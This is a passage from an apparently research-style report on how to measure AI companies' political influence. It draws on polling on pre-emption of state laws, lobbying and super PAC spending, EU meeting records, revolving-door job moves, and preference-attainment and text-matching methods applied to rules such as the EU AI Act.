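Support for limiting the states therefore ranges from 19% to 71%. On the log-odds scale that Gilens used, this is more than twice the step from 50% to 73%. Leaving out unsure respondents narrows the range only a little, to between 25% and 71%. When TechNet repeated its main question after a series of questions about China, start-ups and "fragmented" state laws, its figure rose to 75%. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found 70% of voters against prohibiting state regulation, but its question encouraged that answer by saying that a ban could roll back protections for children.

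These answers can all be sincere, because somebody may prefer one national policy to 50 separate ones and still want states to be free to go further. TechNet did not offer that combination, but Demand Progress did, and a majority chose it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey, asked who should take the lead on regulation; 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. This probably gives a fairer picture of how settled opinion is, but taking the lead is not the same as overriding state law. A researcher should pick the question closest to the text of the bill before knowing the outcome.

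Polls about data centres show how much a middle option matters. In March 2026 Gallup asked people whether they would favour or oppose a data centre in their area to support AI, with no neutral answer. It found 71% opposed and 27% in favour. At about the same time, Annenberg let people choose "neither", and 30% did, leaving 49% opposed and 21% in favour. Among those who took a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's, so nearly all of the difference comes from people without a firm view.

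Such people may make up their minds quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at 61% in June and July, up 12 points from the spring. The Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found in January that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reported that views had worsened by September, though many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. A researcher using a four-year window could easily compare a policy with opinions that the public no longer holds.

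General support for regulation is steadier. Annenberg found that the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer. But "more regulation" is not a proposal that a legislature can adopt or reject, so the dataset cannot include this result.

Public opinion about industry influence cannot replace the measurement either. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of respondents said that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy and 6% said they did not have enough. The poll did not offer "about right" as an answer.

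### Who won the fight over pre-emption?

Companies took different sides in this dispute. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies get relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a moratorium on state laws in a *New York Times* essay and asked for a federal transparency standard. The following month the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a large budget bill, and the attempt that autumn to block state laws through the defence bill also failed.

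President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable". The bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on giving notice, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

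Congress has been slower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. The lawmakers who wrote it introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to that draft. The bill would create federal rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and bar states from adding new duties for developers in those areas. In November Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. By the end of that month Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

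The table scores these events for a company that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

| Decision | Outcome | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Moratorium removed, 99–1 | Loss |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal challenges to state laws, but no law cancelled | Partial win |
| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Bill died | Win |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2026 | Weaker replacement | Partial win |
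| Federal statute, by late November 2026 | None passed | Loss |

A researcher who counts only what Congress did would conclude that the company failed, while one who counts the executive order and the two states would conclude that it did rather well. The results are reversed for a company that wanted states to keep their safety rules. Gilens's design would probably include only the last row, and would leave its outcome undecided until 2029.

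The choice of poll also matters. The Senate vote followed public opinion if we use the Institute for Family Studies' question but went against it if we use TechNet's.

These scores measure preference attainment and not influence, because the White House may have opposed the Utah bill without any company asking.

### What more data could establish

Data on a few more years of proposals could show whether those backed by AI companies are more likely to be adopted than others with the same level of public support, and roughly how much more likely. That would be better evidence than a list of industry victories, because the researcher would have to include the defeats. The 99–1 vote is already enough to refute the claim that supporters of pre-emption always get what they want.

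A positive β₂ would not prove that companies caused the difference, since a governing party may share their views. The dataset would also miss proposals that never became public and changes to a bill's text before it passed. For many companies, those changes matter more than whether the bill passes.

Separating one company's influence from another's would be harder still. If two developers took the same position on 90 of the 99 bills in Congress, only the other nine could help show whether officials followed one developer or the other. Most of those nine would probably fail whatever either company did.

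## What do records of spending, meetings and job moves show?

Researchers can see how hard companies are trying to shape bills before those bills pass or fail. US lobbying reports come out every quarter, some election filings appear within a day, and many European officials publish lists of their meetings. These records measure effort and access, not influence. Their totals are easy to misread because each depends on which companies, subjects and payments someone chose to count.

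### What companies spend on federal lobbying

A US lobbying report covers one client for one quarter. It gives total spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the subjects and bills involved, the lobbyists, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It leaves out which officials the lobbyists spoke to, what the client wanted, and how much was spent on each subject.

The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

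Growth rates like these are reliable only if the counting rule stays the same. Project On Government Oversight's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, cites CNBC figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, which add up to $4.42 million. The two counts probably followed different rules. For instance, a company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, but those firms file reports too, so adding up both sets counts some money twice. Combining CNBC's second-quarter figures with Project On Government Oversight's third-quarter figures would give a rise of 70% instead of 22%.

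Much of this money has little to do with AI regulation. Meta also lobbies on social media and children's safety. In the second quarter OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and a company that wants a defence contract is not necessarily trying to change a rule. A researcher can make a rough estimate by assuming that a company spends the same amount on every item it lists:

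AI regulation spending ≈ total spending × (items on AI regulation ÷ all items)

If a hypothetical company reports spending $6 million on lobbying and lists 30 items, six of them about AI regulation, dividing the money equally among the items gives an estimate of $1.2 million for AI regulation. The true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost $6 million, because the company may have spent most of its money on one bill. The researcher should publish that range with the estimate.

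AI companies do not stand out for how much they spend on lobbying. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by the advocacy group Issue One, estimates that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter, which would be $80 million over a full year. Even if all of that counts as AI lobbying, drug makers spent far more, at roughly $380 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying reports. However, the OpenSecrets figure covers a whole industry, while Issue One's covers only the largest companies.

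Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for six of these companies, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them work for outside firms that represent at least two of the six. Somebody who spends a few hours a week working for Nvidia counts the same as a full-time employee, so the headcount is a poor guide to effort.

### Adjusting for the number of bills

Companies have more to lobby about when Congress writes more bills. The $7.5 million comes to about $76,000 for each of the 99 AI bills in the current Congress, or about $680,000 per bill if we count only the 11 that Saxena reported had cleared committee over the summer.

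Neither figure means much alone, but comparing their trends could be informative. If spending and the number of live bills had both risen by 60% in a year, companies would be spending no more on each bill than before. The figure of 99 is unsuitable because it is a running total for a two-year Congress and can only grow. A better measure would be the number of bills that had a hearing, an amendment or a vote in each quarter. Even this would miss lobbying of agencies, whose decisions can matter as much to a company as a new law.

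Higher spending per bill could still be a sign of weakness. A company has most reason to lobby when a bill threatens it, so its spending may rise because it is losing. Issue One interpreted the spending in early 2026 as damage control after technology companies lost two major lawsuits. Meta's spending then fell by 15% in the second quarter, which does not by itself show that its influence fell by the same amount. Spending is therefore a good measure of how much a company cares about a bill, but a poor measure of whether it is getting the outcome it wants.

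### Lobbying that nobody reports

US law generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time working for that client. A former senator who tells a company whom to call, but never makes the calls, does not have to register. In 2013 the political scientist Tim LaPira estimated for the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, that about half of the people paid to influence policy in Washington were unregistered, and that true spending was about twice the reported amount. If this applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the $7.5 million they reported would mean true spending of about $15 million. But the estimate is old and covers all industries, so it only shows how large the gap could be.

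Technology companies can also gain access to lawmakers through intermediaries. *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) profiles Helen Milby, who raises money for a group of centrist Democrats in Congress and runs a nonprofit that introduces technology executives to members. She also advises the Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed group that wants to shape the party's AI policy. AI companies' lobbying reports would not show that one person does all three.

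Trade associations cause a similar problem because they report their own spending without dividing it among their members. It would be wrong either to credit all of that spending to the AI companies that belong or to leave it out.

### Money for elections

Election filings contain more detail than lobbying reports. A super PAC names its donors and lists each payment for or against a candidate. Groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 20 days of a campaign, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a page that tracks these reports.

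The same dollar can appear several times in spending records. A donor gives to a main committee, which passes the money to another committee, which buys advertisements. *Tech Influence Watch*, by the writer Molly White, tracks AI and cryptocurrency companies' political money together. In September, it listed $444.8 million in contributions, $351.4 million held by committees and $131.3 million spent on federal elections. White warns against adding these figures together because they show the same money at different stages. By October, White had recorded $526.6 million in contributions.

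For AI alone, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to super PACs and groups that need not name their donors at more than $180 million by late September. The center is an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money. After the November election, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported, using White's tracker, that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figures are compatible because donors had given much more than the super PACs spent on candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, still had just over $20 million after the election.

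Pledges are less reliable than either figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

The $79 million is large for an industry that had no such network before August 2025, but cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) puts outside spending at $777.4 million in primaries and $3.2 billion in general-election races with a declared winner. AI groups accounted for about 2% of the combined total.

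Comparisons between AI groups and individual committees depend on which spending is counted. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, reported $471 million in disbursements for 2026 in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Disbursements can include running costs and money passed to other committees. PaidForPolitics credits the same committee with only $41.3 million of spending on decided general-election races, and only this smaller figure measures roughly the same thing as the AI groups' $79 million.

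AI donors could easily have given more. The $180 million they gave is about 0.4% of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which the Campaign Legal Center puts at about $41 billion. The comparison is rough because investors and executives gave much of the money themselves, and the donations did not all fall in one year. Still, it suggests that cost is not what limits their political spending.

Direct donations to candidates are much smaller. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of White's tracker, lists 20 candidates who together received about $2 million from AI companies and executives in races where AI super PACs spent nothing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, received $108,887 and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, received $104,300. Donors who give almost equally to both parties' leaders probably care more about access than about which party wins, though these totals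 combine many donors with different aims.

Federal totals also leave out state politics. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate spending on state races too, so a study of state legislation needs state campaign records.

### Separating the two sides

The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total combines money from donors who disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. A total for "the AI industry" therefore measures how much AI donors care about elections, but not which policies they support.

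The side that wants less AI regulation has raised more money, but Anthropic has donated to supporters of regulation. Even people who follow the subject closely can overlook those donations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, for example, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The ratio between the two sides' spending is more informative. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives figures for the funding and transfers of both networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Stan gives figures for their largest fight, a Democratic primary in New York in which Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him.

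| What the ratio compares | Leading the Future | Public First | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations from the main AI backers | $125 million | $40 million | 3.1 to 1 |
| Money passed to the networks' own super PACs | $40 million | $24.3 million | 1.6 to 1 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8.1 million | $15 million | 0.5 to 1 |

Leading the Future had three times as much money from its main backers, but Public First spent almost twice as much on the race that mattered most to both. Reporting only one row could make either side look dominant. The second row is probably the fairest summary of their election efforts, because it leaves out money that the networks kept or spent on other things.

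The $40 million in the first row includes money that was not for elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money on elections. The nonprofit still passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Because it does not have to name its donors, the super PACs' filings do not show how much of that came from Anthropic.

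Public First PAC, one of the three super PACs, also passed $4.3 million to the other two, so adding up all three committees' receipts would count that money twice.

Leading the Future's records also have gaps. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. When a committee pays a new corporation, the committee's filing may not identify who finally received the money. A watchdog group alleges that routing money this way breaks disclosure rules.

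It is hard to tell the sides apart by their advertisements. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their message on Trump to the audience. Researchers should therefore classify a committee by the policies its sponsors ask for.

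Spending records should also keep people separate from their employers. Koltai traces Leading the Future's $125 million to OpenAI president Brockman and his wife, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and to that firm's founders. OpenAI itself is not on the list. Recording the money as OpenAI's would attribute to the company a position that may be Brockman's alone.

Changes in election spending are as ambiguous as changes in lobbying. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then cut back sharply. Sledge attributes the cutback to public anger about data centres and job losses, but a network could also cut back because it already had enough allies.

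### Who gets meetings?

Members of the US Congress do not have to publish whom they meet. British ministers publish lists of their meetings every quarter, usually with only a few words about the purpose of each. The EU's records are better, but they are split between two sources.

The Transparency Register lists organisations, with their finances and goals, but does not record individual contacts. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) criticises the register because most of the information is voluntary and gets little oversight. The register also makes it hard to find out which laws or members of Parliament an organisation has targeted, or what it asked for.

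Meeting lists fill part of this gap. Parliament has required members in key positions to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2019, and it extended the duty to all members in 2023. The Commission first published meetings only for commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments, then added other managers in 2025. A count of published meetings for 2026 will therefore be higher than one for 2022 even if officials met lobbyists no more often. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same posts over time, or by comparing shares of meetings instead of totals.

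*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI during the final year of negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Of these, 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. In Parliament, corporate interests accounted for 66% of members' meetings on AI in 2023, up from 56% in 2019–2022.

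Industry dominates Commission meetings on most subjects. Transparency International examined meetings on all subjects between December 2014 and June 2015 and found that about 75% were with corporate lobbyists and 18% with non-governmental organisations, a ratio of about four to one. At seven to one, AI companies and their allies therefore had an unusually large share of access in 2023, though the two groups may have sorted organisations differently and their counts are eight years apart.

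When researchers calculate a share of meetings, a courtesy call counts the same as a two-hour discussion of a draft law. The share also depends on what officials wrote in the subject line, since a meeting listed as "digital policy" may have been entirely about AI. As with money, the figure combines companies that want opposite things unless the researcher sorts them by what they asked for.

Suresh and colleagues automated some of this work. They collected position papers from the websites of trade associations, unions and non-governmental organisations, then used software to compare these with members' speeches and amendments. The software recorded a possible link when the texts expressed similar views. The researchers had no list of true links to test this against, so they used indirect evidence, such as whether a member and a lobby had shared each other's posts on Twitter. Their best method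 scored 0.77, meaning it ranked a real pair above a random one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Suresh and colleagues also matched published meetings to lobbies and found 1,365 links between 125 members and 565 organisations. Their data cover all policy areas and end too early for the AI Act, but a researcher could apply the method to it. They left out individual companies because most rely on associations and rarely publish position papers, but large AI developers publish many, so a study of AI would have to include them. A link would still show only agreement, not influence, as Suresh and colleagues stress.

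### Job moves and funded staff

Officials who expect to work for a company may favor it, and former officials have contacts in government. Governments also need staff who understand AI models, and few employers outside the industry can supply them. A count of job moves cannot separate influence from the need for expertise, but researchers can use it to identify which companies have the most personal ties to government.

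Records of job moves between government and companies are patchy. In the United States, registered lobbyists must disclose senior government jobs they have held in the past 20 years, so a researcher can calculate what share of a company's lobbyists have been officials. This misses former officials who join the company in other roles. Former British ministers must seek official advice about jobs they take within two years of leaving office. For most other moves, researchers rely on press releases and LinkedIn profiles, which are more likely to cover well-known people.

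Totals depend heavily on the counting rule, as some well-known cases show.

| Person | From | To | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, 2025 | Not a lobbying job |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, until 2021 | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Three years between the jobs |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, until 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, 2025 | One move or two? |
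| George Osborne | UK chancellor, until 2016 | OpenAI, 2025 | Nine years between the jobs |
| Aura Salla | Meta's head of EU affairs, until 2023 | European Parliament, 2024 | Voters chose her |

A two-year limit would include Kelly, Sunak and Salla but exclude Christiano and Osborne. Counting only lobbyists would also exclude Kelly. White's tracker counts four Andreessen Horowitz employees in White House posts. That is a lot for one investment firm, but before calling it outsized we would need to know how many comparable posts there are and how many are held by people from banks or drug makers.

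Someone who leaves a company for government may share its views or may have left because they disagreed with them. Christiano had worked on AI safety, so his move into government is not evidence that OpenAI wanted weaker rules. The researcher should record each person's former employer and known policy views separately.

Some policy staff never work for an AI company but depend on outside money. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), in Politico, described fellows the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given nearly $3 million to help start Horizon. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Several people in this network favoured stricter rules for advanced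 AI, including licences.

Companies have also paid for congressional staff. Bordelon reported later that year that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that placed six AI fellows in Congress. Neither group of fellows would appear in lobbying reports, because they worked for the officials lobbyists try to reach.

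A fair count would include both programmes and record who funded each fellow, which office they joined and whether they worked on AI bills. Researchers should not assume that fellows share their funders' views. The count would also need to include fellows from programmes with no link to AI money, because an office that cannot afford an AI expert may accept any expert offered free of charge.

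## Do AI laws and rules end up closer to what firms asked for?

To learn who gained from a law, researchers compare what each company asked for with the text that officials adopted, because records of money, meetings and job moves reveal little about the laws that follow. This comparison can show which companies got what they wanted, known as preference attainment, but not why they got it.

### Scoring winners and losers

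The researcher picks one issue, such as how strictly a law makes developers test their models, and places every position on a scale from 0 (no duty) to 100 (the strictest duty anyone proposed). Each actor has an ideal point, the position it would choose if it could write the law alone. Its score is

gain = |ideal point − starting proposal| − |ideal point − outcome|

The vertical bars mean distance in either direction, so a positive gain means the law moved towards the actor's position. Suppose a government proposes a strictness of 60 and the final law has a strictness of 50.

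| Actor | Ideal point | Distance from proposal | Distance from outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 30 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Campaign group | 90 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

The firm's higher score doesn't prove that it had more influence than the campaign group. Suppose the government wanted 45 all along and opened at 60 to leave room for concessions. The firm would still score +10 and the group −10, even if neither had ever spoken to an official. To tell whether lobbying changed the outcome, the researcher needs evidence of what the government wanted before it began, such as an early internal draft.

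The scores also depend on the starting point. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) uses the same formula but replaces the proposal with the "reversion point", the position that would apply if no law passed. If the reversion point is 0 in the example, the firm's gain is still +10, but the campaign group's gain changes from −10 to +50. The negotiations weakened the rule, but the group still got a much stricter one than if no law had passed.

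Dür and colleagues asked European Commission officials where interest groups stood on 112 issues from 70 proposals made between 2008 and 2010. Business lost 1.8 points on average, while citizen groups gained 25.2. Business gained 9.6 points on issues where interest groups mostly agreed and lost 8.7 where their positions were far apart.

This is good evidence that business does not always get its way in the EU, but a different baseline could reverse the ranking. The median reversion point was 0, business wanted 27, the outcome was 50 and the Commission wanted 70. Citizen groups wanted more than the Commission. The outcome was 4 points closer than the reversion point to what business wanted, and 50 points closer to what citizen groups wanted. If the Commission's position is the baseline instead, business gains 20 points and citizen groups lose 20. This is only a rough check because the medians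 combine many issues, but *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) also found that results change when researchers take the reversion point into account.

Comparing a law with the reversion point shows who benefits from having the law at all, and comparing it with the proposal shows who benefits from changes made during the negotiations. A study of AI laws should publish both comparisons, because someone who wants to make industry look powerful can report only the second.

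Companies may also ask for more than they want, as Dür warns, but this makes the measured gain wrong only if the firm's real ideal point lies above the outcome. If the firm in the example asked for 30 but really wanted 40, its gain is still +10, because both distances shrink by ten points. If it really wanted 55, it gained nothing, because the law moved past its ideal point and ended up just as far away on the other side.

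A bigger problem is that some issues matter more than others. Dür points out that a group could succeed on only 20% of issues and still be quite influential if those are the ones it cares about most. Researchers should therefore score each provision separately and decide which ones matter most to each company before looking at the outcome.

### Tracing the wording

Researchers can also look for a company's own words in the law, for example by searching for sequences of five or more words that appear in both the company's submission and the final text but not in the earlier draft. *Public Pressure* similarly uses plagiarism-detection methods to match individual comments on US agency rules to the campaigns behind them.

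A long shared passage is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may come from a third document. If a company and a legislator both copy a definition from a California statute, their texts will match even if neither has read the other's. Researchers should therefore discard any passage that also appears in older laws, technical standards or other groups' submissions.

Text matching can also miss important changes. A 50-word clause contains 46 five-word sequences. Changing "shall" to "should" alters at most five of them, so at least 89% of the sequences still match, although the clause no longer imposes a duty.

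Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tested for this problem in rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used software to compare each obligation in a proposed rule with the final version, and treated very similar wording as a minor edit. They then judged the same pairs themselves, without seeing the software's answers, by asking whether a company would have to behave differently. Of 116 obligations that drew comments from at least five people or organisations, the software classed 58 as minor edits, while Fan and Yao classed only 15 that way.

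Deletions are even harder to trace. If a legislature removes an audit requirement at a company's request, the final law contains no text to match against that request. The researcher has to start from the earlier version, list every clause that disappeared, and check who had asked for its removal. This method still misses any duty the drafters never wrote down because they expected companies to object.

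### Coding with language models

Language models can compare meanings as well as words. Suresh and colleagues gave models the old and new text of amendments in the European Parliament and asked what a lobbyist who wanted the change would say. The models correctly treated a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation. But they tended to invent content when an amendment deleted a whole article or added a new one, so the researchers left out about 16,000 of their 105,000 amendments. A study of AI companies would need to include such amendments, because a company may have lobbied to have an article deleted.

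Any such coding needs checking against human judgement. At least two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 90% of a bill's clauses stay the same, a model that labels every clause "unchanged" agrees with the human coders 90% of the time. Chance would produce the same figure, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. In Fan and Yao's study, κ was 0.82 when a language model classified whether a comment addressed a particular obligation. It was only 0.14 when the similarity software was used to separate minor edits from real changes, so only the language model was good enough for its task.

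A model can be accurate on average and still bias the comparison between types of organisation. Suppose a company and a citizen group each make 100 requests and win 40. If the model recognises 90% of the company's wins, because the company's lawyers cite exact clauses, but only 60% of the group's, the researcher will count 36 wins for the company and 24 for the group. The model's accuracy should therefore be similar for each type of organisation.

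The choice of model matters too, because the main model suppliers are among the companies under study. Fan and Yao used OpenAI's GPT-5. A researcher measuring OpenAI's influence could hide company names from the model and repeat the coding with a competitor's model.

### Do agencies change rules after public comments?

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from US agencies, which publish their proposed rules and the comments they receive. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

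Later studies suggest that agencies acknowledge many comments without acting on them. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the study, reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate that company's influence.

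Whether agencies grant a request also depends on its type. *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language, but to a significantly smaller share of the requests for a change in policy. A company could therefore win most of its requests without winning any of the important ones.

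Fan and Yao's results are harder to reconcile with a strong business bias. Their sample contains 12,243 proposed obligations. The EPA revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 52% of the rest. But commenters addressed only 684 obligations in total, so most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Within a single rule, the link between comments and revisions was too weak to distinguish from chance. The EPA was also about as likely to revise an obligation that somebody had opposed (62%) as one that somebody had supported (68%).

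This doesn't refute Yackee and Yackee, because Fan and Yao counted a revision whether it made the obligation stricter or weaker, and so could not tell whether it moved towards the commenter. They also had to guess from comments' titles which comments came from organisations. But their study shows that agencies have many other reasons to revise a rule, including court cases and their own second thoughts.

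### Who supplies evidence on AI rules?

Tran and colleagues extended this research to AI in November 2026. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information, from ten agencies. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, and the researchers kept 2,664 after removing duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages.

Researchers tested for information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material. They used a language model to extract every source that each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

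| Commenter | Sources cited at equal length, compared with business |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work. If so, counting only comments submitted in a company's own name would miss some of the evidence submitted on its behalf.

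The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities.

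These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research through public comments. They are much weaker evidence about capture in general, because companies can also supply information in private meetings or in testimony to Congress. Counting citations is also a crude way to measure evidence. A comment that describes a developer's unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing, yet it might persuade an official more than ten academic papers would. The "business" category covers companies of every kind, so the results may not hold for the few that build the largest models.

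Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not yet led to one. If those dockets do lead to rules, the data could become much more useful, since researchers would already have a dated record of what each company said.

### What happened to the EU's AI Act?

The European Union has already proposed, adopted and amended a major AI law. Before drafting it, the Commission ran a public consultation in 2020 that drew 1,216 contributions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous contributors.

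Respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, from 1 to 5. Businesses gave an average rating of 4.18 and non-governmental organisations 4.72, so businesses wanted laxer rules but still rated the requirements as important. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

Using these ratings as ideal points would be a mistake, because a company can call human oversight "very important" and still want the weakest version of it. Only 52 of the 201 business respondents were technology firms. The questionnaire also came two years before ChatGPT, so it did not ask how to treat general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. That issue later divided negotiators most, and the rules for these models changed a great deal from one version to the next.

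| Version | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific duties |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some of the rules for high-risk systems, with details to follow later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Duties for all "foundation models", including risk reduction and registration |
| Final law, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, with testing and incident reporting for those that pose "systemic risk" |

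As an invented example, suppose a researcher scores the Commission's 2021 version at 0, Parliament's June 2023 version at 70 and the final law at 45, and a developer wanted 20. The final law is 25 points closer to what the developer wanted than Parliament's version was, but 5 points further away than the Commission's. It will therefore look like a lobbying victory to campaigners who compare it with Parliament's version and a new burden to companies that compare it with the Commission's.

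*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, and the final law does not classify them that way. But France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules in late 2023, and France and Germany had AI start-ups of their own to protect. OpenAI might therefore have got much the same result without lobbying. The law also lets developers show compliance by following a code of practice, so how strict it is depends partly on what the code contains.

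The later delays are easier to score because they can be measured in months. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU then amended the law through the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reported that the rules for high-risk systems would now apply from December 2, 2027 for one set of systems and August 2, 2028 for the other. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the companies got delays of 16 and 12 months. They got no delay to the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 as planned.

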